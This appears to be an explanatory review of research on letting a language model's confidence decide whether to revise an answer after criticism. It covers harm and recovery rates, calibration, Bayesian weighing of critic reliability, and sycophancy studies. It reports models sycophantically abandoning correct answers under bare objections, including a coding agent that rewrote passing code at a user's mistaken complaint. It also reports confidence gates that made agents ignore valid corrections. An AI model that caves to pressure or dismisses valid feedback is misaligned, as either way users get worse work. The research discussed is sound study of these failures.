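# Training language models to let their own uncertainty decide when to revise

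## What does it mean to revise an answer only when unsure of it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. When someone tells the model that its answer is wrong, it can keep the answer or change it. Researchers have tried to make that choice depend on the model's *confidence*, its own estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, so that the model defends answers it is sure of and reconsiders the others. The *draft* is the model's first answer, given before any criticism. A *critique* is a claim from a user, a reviewer model or a tool that the draft is wrong. A *bare objection* is a critique with no reason, evidence or failing case. The *gate* is the rule or trained component that decides whether the model keeps or revises the draft.

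*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) traces one exchange in which a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs tests) had to add a class to a Python web library to preserve cookies while a client logs in to a server. By the fourth turn, the agent had finished the class and run the project's tests. A simulated user then wrote that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to redo it. The complaint was mistaken, because the code passed all 153 hidden tests used to grade the task. The agent apologised and rewrote the file, and the new version failed three of those tests.

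A second agent on the same task had a gate that required it to write a private list of claims about its work, each with evidence and a probability, before it could see the user's next message. For the cookie handling, it recorded 0.95 and cited a passing test. Under its instructions, if the user's complaint named no specific fault, it had to keep any claim at 0.5 or above and ask what had failed. The agent kept its claim and asked, and all 153 tests still passed. The gate consisted entirely of written instructions, with no training, and this one chosen session illustrates the mechanism without showing how often it matters.

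The critic in such an exchange is often another model, and model critics raise many false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had each of ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them correct. Three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code, while the other seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), which pairs an author model with a critic to solve mathematics problems, the critic rejected one solution at every stage although human referees judged it correct up to minor revisions.

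Revising after a false alarm does not always do damage, though. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for programming contests, examines 19 cases in which faulty generated tests failed a correct solution, and none of these false alarms turned a success into a failure. Both kinds of agent can run code to check a complaint, whereas a model that answers from memory has much less to check it against.

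### Four outcomes of a revision

The draft and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. A correct draft can stay correct (*correct kept*) or become wrong (*harmful flip*). A wrong draft can become correct (*helpful flip*) or stay wrong (*error kept*). Error kept includes cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another and cases where a good critique changes nothing. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) documents that in multi-agent mathematics systems where a reviewer only advises and another role decides what to submit, correct warnings often leave the next candidate unchanged.

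Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, turns the four counts into two rates. The *harm rate* H is the share of initially correct drafts that revision makes wrong. The *recovery rate* R is the share of initially wrong drafts that revision makes correct. Let A be the initial accuracy. Out of N drafts, A × N are correct and revision loses a fraction H of them; (1 − A) × N are wrong and revision repairs a fraction R of those. Subtract the losses from the gains, divide by N, and the change in accuracy is

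$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of correct ones. Here is what it does to 1,000 drafts from a model that is right half the time and from one that is right nine times in ten:

| | Initial accuracy 50% | Initial accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kept | 450 | 810 |
| Harmful flips | 50 | 90 |
| Helpful flips | 150 | 30 |
| Errors kept | 350 | 70 |
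| Accuracy after revision | 60% | 84% |

The same procedure, with the same rates, raises the weaker model's accuracy by ten points and lowers the stronger one's by six, because the stronger model has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil. Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even accuracy, R / (R + H), which is 75% here. Revising every answer lowers accuracy for a model that starts above that level.

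Real models can also lose accuracy by revising, even when they rarely spoil a correct draft, if nearly all their drafts are already correct. Zhang's study of 29 models revising their own answers includes two cases in which the model corrected 35% of its wrong drafts. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy on the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19% of its correct drafts. Llama-3.1-70B spoiled only 5.4% of its correct drafts on the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89%, above the break-even point of about 87% where gains and losses from revision cancel out. Because the tasks differ, the comparison doesn't show which model is better at revising.

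*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already split self-correction this way, into "confidence", the ability to keep correct answers, and "critique", the ability to fix wrong ones. It scores confidence as one minus the harm rate and critique as the recovery rate, so "confidence" here is not a probability the model assigns to its answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its correct answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B kept only 91.7% but fixed 44.9%, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

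Prompting mostly improves one ability while weakening the other. Averaged over three benchmarks, a prompt urging Llama3-8B to trust itself raised its confidence score from 90.9% to 96.2% but lowered its critique score from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt urging it to look for errors raised the critique score to 48.7% but lowered the confidence score to 67.8%. Yang and colleagues could raise both scores together only by further training. A gate is meant to achieve the same result by revising only some drafts, so it needs an estimate of how likely each draft is to be right.

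### Four ways to read confidence

*Token-probability confidence*, the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer, is the measure of uncertainty that takes the least computation, because the model already computes those probabilities when it generates the answer. The score measures how expected the wording was, which is related to whether the answer is true but not the same, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing can score low.

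Another approach is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model gives to the token for "true". This probability is called P(True). Because a model may split the probability among variants of the same word, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings, including versions in capitals and with a leading space.

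*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes out. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and the full response, then asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). This method doesn't need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, but the numbers can be nearly useless. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave a readable number on only 3 of 50 hard competition problems. Those three averaged 0.92, although the model got nearly every problem on the test wrong.

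The last method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten samples give the same answer, confidence in it is 80%. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and the result can only be a multiple of 10%. The method is also unreliable when a question has many right answers, such as "name a year that is divisible by 5 and not a leap year", because the model's answers may all be correct and still differ.

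No single measure of a model's uncertainty is clearly best. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that agreement tracked correctness best (a rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but that stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, the differences are within the noise, and none of the three measures was reliable enough to use alone.

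### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. It is usually measured by *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often one would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

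Suppose that seven of ten answers are right and three are wrong. Model X gives each answer 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model Y gives the right answers 95% confidence and the wrong ones 85%. It is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29, because its confidence is off by 5 points on the right answers and 85 points on the wrong ones. Its AUROC is still 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

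A gate can use model Y's confidence to choose which answers to revise. With a threshold of 90%, it reopens exactly the three wrong answers. Model X gives all ten answers the same confidence, so any threshold reopens all of them or none, which amounts to always revising or never revising. Rescaling can correct model Y's confidence values afterwards, and a rescaling that preserves their order doesn't change AUROC. No such rescaling can make model X's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

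The accuracy identity gives the same answer in numbers. Return to the model that is right 90% of the time, and suppose the harm and recovery rates stay at 10% and 30% for whatever drafts the gate reopens. A gate that reopens a fifth of 1,000 drafts at random repairs 6 errors and spoils 18 correct answers, a net loss of 12. A gate that reopens 70% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones repairs 21 and spoils 9, a net gain of 12. (The constant rates are a generous assumption. As Zhang points out, an uncertain answer may simply stay wrong after a second pass.)

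Calibration matters even when a model discriminates well, because a fixed cutoff such as Bui's 0.5 only makes sense if a confidence of 0.5 means roughly even odds of being right. With that cutoff, Model Y would defend all three of its errors. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that methods strong in either calibration or discrimination tended to be weaker in the other, and that the method relying on the model's self-assessment was the worst calibrated of those tested.

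Current uncertainty signals separate correct answers from incorrect ones much less well than a gate needs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature, and uses it to withhold doubtful answers. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way discards 52% of the correct answers. A gate would do less damage because it would reopen those answers instead of discarding them, but it would still expose half of the correct drafts to the harm rate. The loss of correct answers becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which is higher than any reported for knowledge-heavy questions.

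### Two early experiments

In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions. A simulated user then challenged each answer, and the models confirmed or changed it. On average they changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The 46% is an average over five challenges, some of which invoked a teacher or a PhD, though people often attribute it to the question "Are you sure?" alone, as Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) do in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. Models changed 27.3% of their answers after the plain question and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Gupta and colleagues also found that models followed the user 14 to 50 points more often when told which answer the user preferred, with no argument for it.

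The FlipFlop models could somewhat tell when they were wrong. GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones. It still lost 6.4 percentage points of accuracy, as the identity predicts for a strong model, because it started with far more correct answers than wrong ones and abandoning a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one.

*Confidence Matters* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2024) used that observation to decide which answers to revise. It gave GPT-3.5 100 GSM8K problems and classed each answer as confident or unsure by whether repeated runs agreed. The model was then told that its answer contained problems and asked to find and fix them. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the 13 unsure questions and fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the 87 confident ones. Rechecking every answer lowered overall accuracy from 75.6% to 72.4%, while rechecking only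 the unsure ones raised it to 77.1%. A simpler version replaces the repeated runs with a single prompt telling the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and update it otherwise. If the answer changes, a follow-up question has the model decide on a final answer. Across five benchmarks, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% without revision, 82.5% when told to find problems, and 86.9% with the confidence prompt and follow-up. Most of the benefit came from not changing correct answers to wrong ones, and the gain over not revising at all was under two points.

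## How should confidence in an answer and trust in the critic be weighed?

Li and colleagues' confidence prompt gave GPT-4 the same instruction no matter who was objecting. That can't be the best policy, because a model that is 80% confident has good reason to keep its answer when the critic is guessing, but little reason to when the critic is right 95% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how to weigh the model's confidence against the critic's reliability.

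### A critic that names another answer

Take a question with two possible answers. The model picks A with confidence c. A critic who is right with probability q, and whose errors have nothing to do with the model's, picks B. Either A is right and the critic is wrong, which has probability c(1 − q), or B is right and so is the critic, which has probability (1 − c)q. Nothing else fits, so the chance that the draft is right is now

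$$P(\text{draft right}) = \frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q) + (1-c)q}$$

The draft is the better bet when c(1 − q) exceeds (1 − c)q. Both sides contain −cq, which cancels and leaves c > q. The model should keep its draft when its confidence is higher than the critic's accuracy. (With more than two options the threshold stays the same, provided that wrong picks by the model and by the critic scatter evenly over the other options.)

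The rule depends on how well c is calibrated. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the draft still has a 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, chance of being right after the critic disagrees, so the model should keep it. But if the model is overconfident and answers like this one are right only 60% of the time, the true chance is 0.18 / 0.46, or 39%, and the model should switch.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation as the ideal for advice of stated accuracy. By this rule, Gemma 3 12B should have switched answers only when its confidence was below 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the advice's accuracy, but it switched at confidences up to 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively.

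*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) trains models to follow the rule. A source contradicts the model's first answer and states how often it is right, and the model should switch only if that figure exceeds the strength of the evidence for the first answer. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should change an answer with 70% support but not one with 80%. Training raised the accuracy of these decisions from 64% to 84% in Qwen2.5-7B, though the model still required about 0.1 more reliability than the rule does. The evidence for the first answer came from cues in the prompt with known reliabilities, so the test measures how well a model weighs evidence, not whether it knows how likely its own answers are to be right.

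The same calculation is simpler in odds. A draft with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 4 to 1, and a contradiction from a critic that is right 70% of the time divides those odds by 0.7/0.3, leaving about 1.7 to 1. Bui writes this as a sum of logarithms, with one term for the evidence the agent had before the critic replied and another for what the reply adds. An agent that assesses its draft only after reading the reply may lower the first term too, and so count the criticism twice.

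### A bare objection

A user who writes only "that's wrong" names no alternative, and a single accuracy figure no longer describes the critic. Two rates do: the *hit rate* h, the share of wrong drafts to which the critic objects, and the *false-alarm rate* f, the share of right drafts to which it objects. After an objection,

$$P(\text{draft right}) = \frac{cf}{cf + (1-c)h}$$

If a critic objects to 20% of correct drafts (f = 0.2) and 80% of wrong ones (h = 0.8), an objection lowers confidence in a draft from 90% to 69%, or from 50% to 20%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters. Here an objection divides the odds that the draft is right by four, so the draft is still more likely right than wrong if the initial confidence c was above 0.8.

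A critic that objects to everything has f = h, so its objections carry no information. The simulated user in the FlipFlop experiment was such a critic, and a model that knew this would have had no reason to lower its confidence. The strict reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test were less extreme, rejecting roughly half of all correct code. Even if they caught every error, an objection from one of them would only halve the odds that a draft was correct, for example lowering confidence in it from 80% to 67%.

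Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested an automatic check on arithmetic solutions by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. The check turns a written solution into a small program, changes one number in the question, runs the program to predict the new answer, and asks the model the changed question. A mismatch counts as an objection. The check objected to 83.6% of wrong solutions and 45.5% of right ones, so an objection divides the odds that a solution is right by only 1.84. Many of the mismatches occurred because the model answered the changed question wrongly, which it did over 70% of the time. A match was stronger evidence than a mismatch, since 60.6% of the solutions that passed were right, compared with 31.6% of all solutions.

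### What a revision is worth

Doubting a draft is not yet a reason to revise it, because the model may fail to find anything better. Write p for the chance that the draft is right after the objection, R for the repair rate (Zhang's recovery rate) and B for the break rate (Zhang's harm rate). Revision pays when

$$(1-p)\,R > p\,B$$

The accuracy identity also applies to a single answer, so the draft is worth keeping when p is above R / (R + B).

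In the earlier example, an objection lowered confidence in the draft from c = 0.9 to 69%. Of 1,000 such drafts, 308 are wrong and 692 are right. With a repair rate of 0.4 and a break rate of 0.1, revision fixes 123 of the wrong drafts and spoils 69 of the right ones, so the model should revise even though its draft is more likely right than wrong. Without the objection, revision would have fixed 40 drafts and spoiled 90. The break-even point is p = 0.8. Because the objection divided the odds by four, the model should keep its draft after such an objection only if its initial confidence was above 94%.

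This threshold is much higher than most people would guess, and it rises further when revision rarely breaks correct answers. Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents broke passing work at a rate of about 0.02. With R still at 0.4, the agent should reopen any answer it is less than 95% confident in after the objection.

Hegde states the condition in terms of the critic's *precision*, the share of flagged drafts that are wrong. Precision has to exceed B / (R + B), where R is the share of wrong drafts that a retry fixes and B is the share of right drafts that it spoils. In that experiment a separate detector flagged 540 of 1,319 solutions, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. A second attempt fixed 58 of the wrong ones and spoiled 50 of the right ones, a net gain of eight. The detector's precision was 87.6%, slightly above the 85.9% needed. A perfect detector with the same number of retries would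 have produced a net gain of about 66, as would doubling the repair rate.

The break rate also depends on whether a critic checks the new answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) analyses a loop in which a model draws fresh answers until a critic accepts one, and shows that, with enough draws, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. For a model that is right 90% of the time and a critic with f = 0.2 and h = 0.8, that is 720 of every 740 accepted answers, or 97%. The gain disappears if the critic misjudges the same question the same way on every draw.

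Revision also uses computation, and a gate can subtract a penalty for that from the expected gain. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, trained a small controller that chooses, after each round, whether to keep the current answer, return to an earlier one or run another round of critique and revision. The controller solved 68.4% of reasoning problems, close to the 68.8% solved by running four rounds on every problem, while using 53% of the computation. The first drafts alone solved 60.3%.

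### When harmful flips cost more

All of this counts a spoiled answer and a repaired one as equal and opposite. Often they aren't: a user who has already acted on a correct answer loses more from its withdrawal than another user gains from a late correction. If a harmful flip costs k times what a helpful flip gains, the draft is worth keeping when p is above R / (R + kB). With the rates used so far:

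| Cost of a harmful flip, relative to the gain from a helpful one | Keep if the chance of being right, after the objection, is above | Initial confidence this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 33% | 67% |

The draft that started at 90% confidence is now at 69%, and it is worth revising only in the first row. The choice between revising and keeping it changes at a cost ratio of about 1.8.

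One of Bui's code-review tests shows how much can hang on that ratio. A reviewer complained about finished patches, sometimes wrongly. Without a list of claims and confidences, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke working code after 5 of 28 mistaken complaints and made no edit after 4 of 24 valid ones. With the list, it broke nothing after 27 mistaken complaints but made no edit after 10 of 26 valid ones. If the two kinds of complaint are equally common and an ignored report counts as a missed repair, the agent without the list makes the cheaper mistakes at equal costs. The agent with the list overtakes it once breaking working code costs more than about 1.2 times as much as missing a bug. (These counts are tiny, and by final pass rate the agent with the list did better, 14 of 53 against 7 of 52.)

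### What a gate on confidence alone takes for granted

Put together, the rule for a bare objection is to keep the draft when

$$\frac{c}{1-c} > \frac{h}{f} \times \frac{R}{kB}$$

A gate that uses only confidence replaces the right-hand side with a constant. This amounts to assuming that every critic is equally good, that the critic's errors are independent of the model's, and that the content of a critique doesn't matter.

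**Critic quality varies.** In Bui's tests on code patch reviews, a mechanical cutoff of 0.75 blocked valid corrections. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right work kept and the share of wrong work fixed, fell from 0.77 for the weakest of four models and 0.56 for the strongest to 0.50, the score of an agent that ignores all feedback. Claim lists also did harm on financial questions, where pass rates for the four smaller models fell from 66–74% to 20–52%. Those models' first guesses were often wrong, and over 70% of the replies contained a useful hint.

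Training has the same problem if it ignores how reliable the source is. Yang and Yeung rewarded a model for resisting pressure and for accepting testimony, without labelling whether the source was reliable, and the model learned a general level of deference. As they raised the weight on accepting testimony, the rate at which the model followed reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but the rate at which it rejected a source no better than a coin flip fell from 85% to 0%. No weight made the model both follow the reliable sources and reject the unreliable one.

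Telling the model how reliable the critic is helps only if the stated reliability is accurate and the model uses it. Yang and Yeung's trained model accepted whatever the source claimed about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source, the model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. Models weigh reliability even less well when it isn't stated. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models numerical questions, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different answer. The models revised their answers hardly more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones, and an outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models did no better, though the newest one tested was GPT-5.

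A critic becomes less trustworthy over several rounds, even if its f and h never change, because the easy cases drop out. Suppose half of the first drafts are right. With f = 0.2 and h = 0.8, 80% of the drafts the critic accepts are right. If only a fifth of the next round's answers are right, that share falls to 50%. *FormalRx* (2026), on translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, reports this kind of drop after the first round, along with needless rewrites of translations that were already correct.

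A question that is hard for the model may also be hard for the critic, in which case their errors are not independent and the critic's accuracy, q, varies between questions. For example, a critic might be right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on questions where the model's confidence is 0.8 and 50% where it is 0.6. When the critic disagrees, a gate that uses the average keeps the 0.8 drafts and switches away from the 0.6 drafts. Both decisions are wrong, because the 0.8 drafts then have a 31% chance of being right and the 0.6 drafts have a 60% chance.

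The effect of a second objection depends on how correlated the critics' errors are. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) works out hit and false-alarm rates for several critics whose errors are independent, given whether the claim is true. Under that assumption, if each critic has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, each objection divides the odds that the draft is correct by four, and two objections lower its chance of being correct from 90% to 36%. If the second critic is a copy of the first and repeats its verdict, the chance should stay at 69%, the value after the first objection. Evidence on how far real models share their errors comes later.

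A critique's content affects how much to trust it. "This input crashes your function" is more trustworthy than "the cookie handling doesn't seem right", because a person who can produce a crashing input is rarely wrong about it. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong drafts (h = 0.8) and 1% of correct ones (f = 0.01), its objection lowers confidence in a draft from 95% to 19%. If f is 0.2, confidence falls only to 83%. A gate that uses only confidence in the draft treats both messages the same. Content also affects the repair rate, since a critic may be good at judging answers but bad at explaining what is wrong with them. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that check drawings produced by code, recommends measuring the two abilities separately for that reason.

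### A prior in place of a fixed rule

The same problem arises when a language model looks up web pages or databases before answering and finds text that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue that no fixed policy can settle such conflicts well, whether it is to trust the text, trust memory or always apply the same blend of the two.

In their argument, a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Let π be the share of documents that are right. A fixed policy has one average score on right documents and another on wrong ones, and the weighted average of the two is a straight line in π. The best possible score at each π forms a curve that bends upwards and lies on or above every such line. A fixed policy's line can touch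 the curve, but wherever it falls below, someone who knows π can score higher.

To test this, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, which asks the same questions with supplied facts that are right, missing or wrong. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that follow the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 (right minus wrong answers, per hundred) when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. A method scoring 70 and −65 would lose points overall if the facts were right less than about 48% of the time. Methods that relied on memory avoided these losses but gained much less when the facts were right.

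When a model and a text disagree, the size of the disagreement doesn't show which is right. AdaCAD, an existing method, pushes the model further towards the text the more the text changes its predicted next words. On wrong documents, this push averaged 0.375 when the model knew the correct answer and 0.367 when it didn't. When the model knew the answer and the document was wrong, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time, against 20% for the same model reading normally. A gate that treated a large drop in confidence after criticism as proof of a mistake would have the same problem.

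Their own system has the model write down what it knows before answering and attach a calibrated probability to each statement. It then adjusts the probability of every answer that rests on the document, using the stated π, the share of documents that are right. The system learned its probabilities in a setting where a quarter of documents were right, so when π is one half it triples the odds, which raises a 40% candidate to 67%. With π set to the true share, the system beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points with Qwen when between a tenth and half of the documents were right. The advantage vanished when nearly all documents were right, as the theory predicts.

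The method depends on someone knowing π and on the model's probabilities staying accurate on other data. On ClashEval, an outside test in which 89% of documents contained altered facts, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. It scored −29, while a method that ignored the documents and often abstained scored −10. On questions about housing law, which the model mostly got wrong, it had little knowledge to weigh against the text, and simply answering from the text worked better.

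For a gate, π corresponds to how often this population of critics is right. The value should differ between professional code reviewers and anonymous users, and it may not be possible to tell from the critique alone which kind of critic wrote it.

### Measuring how much updating is too much

Because a model is sometimes right to update its answer, counting how often it does so is a poor measure of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) propose two measures in *BASIL* that don't require knowing the right answer. They asked models to estimate probabilities in tasks such as predicting how a conversation will end or judging whether an action is moral. Each model made the estimate with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the user's opinion ("I believe...").

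The *descriptive* measure is the change in log-odds between these versions. The change from the third-party version to the user version measures the extra weight a model gives an opinion because the user holds it. For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion moved the log-odds by 0.398 and a third party's opinion moved them by 0.323, so only 0.075 was specific to the user. For Llama 3.2 1B, the user's opinion moved the log-odds by 1.16, enough to take a 50% estimate to 76%, and nearly all of that shift was specific to the user.

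The *normative* measure is how much further a user's opinion pushes the model from the probability its own estimates imply. The model states a prior, then estimates how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' theorem turns these into the probability the model should report. When Llama 3.2 3B already gave the outcome too high a probability, the user's opinion raised its error by 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model's probability was too low, the opinion lowered the error by 0.087. Atwell and colleagues regard this improvement as luck, because social pressure happened to cancel a reluctance to update.

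They also fine-tuned the 1B model on answers that agreed with its own Bayesian figure. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with supervised training and to 0.41 with preference training, and the model's Bayesian error fell too. But after supervised training, the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had partly learned to treat everyone's opinion like the user's.

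A low Bayesian error doesn't make a model's confidence fit for a gate to act on, because the model can be perfectly consistent with a prior that is badly wrong. The target figure also gives the opinion itself no weight, which amounts to assuming f = h. That is reasonable for a stranger's view of a moral dilemma but wrong for a programmer describing their own system. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how closely a model's expressed confidence in a claim follows the user's apparent confidence in it, has the same limit if one reads zero as the ideal.

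A better target would be for the model to update exactly as much as the critic's record justifies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as updating more than this. It finds that sycophancy and useful updating rely on partly overlapping model components, so training that suppresses one may weaken the other.

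## Do language models already use their confidence when they decide whether to change an answer?

Ideally, a model would keep its draft when its confidence exceeds the critic's accuracy. Models not trained to follow this rule still give up some answers more readily than others, and several experiments have measured how much of the difference confidence explains.

### Advice from a source of stated accuracy

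Kumaran and colleagues, whose switching points were quoted earlier, gave Gemma 3 12B (a small open model from Google) 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. They measured confidence as the model's probability for the option it chose, corrected by *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores (its *logits*) by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On 40,000 separate questions, the model was right 75.6% of the time, and the corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88. This is a better confidence signal than most gates would have.

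A second prompt then repeated the question and reported another language model's answer and its accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. Kumaran and colleagues had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the answer this way wouldn't work with human subjects, who remember what they said, but a language model has access only to what is in its prompt. They tested every question with all 36 combinations of accuracy, advice, and shown or hidden first answer.

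| Adviser's answer | Model's first answer | Answers changed | Final confidence, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Hidden | 85.0% | 0.300 too low |
| Opposite | Shown | 39.2% | 0.086 too high |
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0.001 too high |
| None | Shown | 0% | 0.210 too high |
| Same | Hidden | near 0% | 0.051 too high |
| Same | Shown | 0% | 0.090 too high |

Averaged over the three kinds of advice, the model changed 32.5% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The 12% in the table follows from the other hidden-answer figures. The last column shows the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' theorem gives from its initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

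The model changed 12% of its answers without learning anything new, when it was only asked the same question again in slightly different wording, with some randomness in how it picked its words. Counting changed answers after an objection therefore overstates how often the objection persuaded the model, unless the experiment also measures how often answers change when the question is repeated with no objection.

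Gemma's switching points (0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 for advisers that were 50%, 60% and 70% accurate) come from the trials in which the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden. In those trials, the chance of switching hardly fell as confidence rose, until it dropped sharply around the switching point. Under the rule, a model switches when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. On a two-option question, the chosen answer always has at least 50% confidence, so a model following the rule would never switch because of a 50% adviser, which is no better than chance. The switching point can be read as the accuracy the model in effect assigns to the adviser. Gemma treated the 50% adviser as if it were right 77% of the time, and the 60% adviser as if it were right 92% of the time.

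The model was more likely to keep answers it was surer of and to follow more accurate advisers, but when an adviser disagreed, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem prescribes. When an adviser agreed, its confidence rose by about 1.1 times the ideal amount. The ratio for disagreement was 3.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues regard the asymmetry as evidence against plain sycophancy, which they expect to exaggerate the response to agreement as well as disagreement. But a model that had learned to back down when contradicted would show the same asymmetry, so I don't think this settles the cause.

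### When the first answer stays in view

In an ordinary conversation the model can still see its draft, so the "shown" rows are closer to normal use than the switching points are. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21, with nothing else changed. People also rate an option more highly once they have chosen it, which psychologists call *choice-supportive bias*.

Kumaran and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the model's bias toward keeping an answer it can see. To check whether the model was copying the visible answer without rereading the question, they used a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, which were always right. The bias persisted when the prompt contained all the facts needed, using invented cities and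 their latitudes, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. The bias disappeared when the model was told that the visible answer came from a different language model. It then changed 33.2% of answers when it could see them and 31.3% when it couldn't.

Attachment to its own answer and overreaction to disagreement bias a model in opposite directions. In the "shown" condition with a contrary adviser, the two effects nearly cancelled for Gemma 3 12B, and for Gemma 3 27B the remaining error was 0.007. They cancel on average by luck, which is not a sound policy, because whether the draft is visible has no bearing on whether it is right. The cancellation also depends on the model. GPT-4o switched 83.8% of the time with its answer in view and 87.9% with it hidden, and its final confidence was 0.25 too low even with the answer in view.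 OpenAI's o1-preview was more like Gemma, at 36.2% and 81.8%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so it had no usable gate for deciding when to revise.

### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its confidence by choosing not to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%.

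GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, when it could not abstain, predicted which questions it would later skip. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, how easily the relevant facts could be looked up, or the question's topic and wording. The cutoff was gradual. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence, and each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

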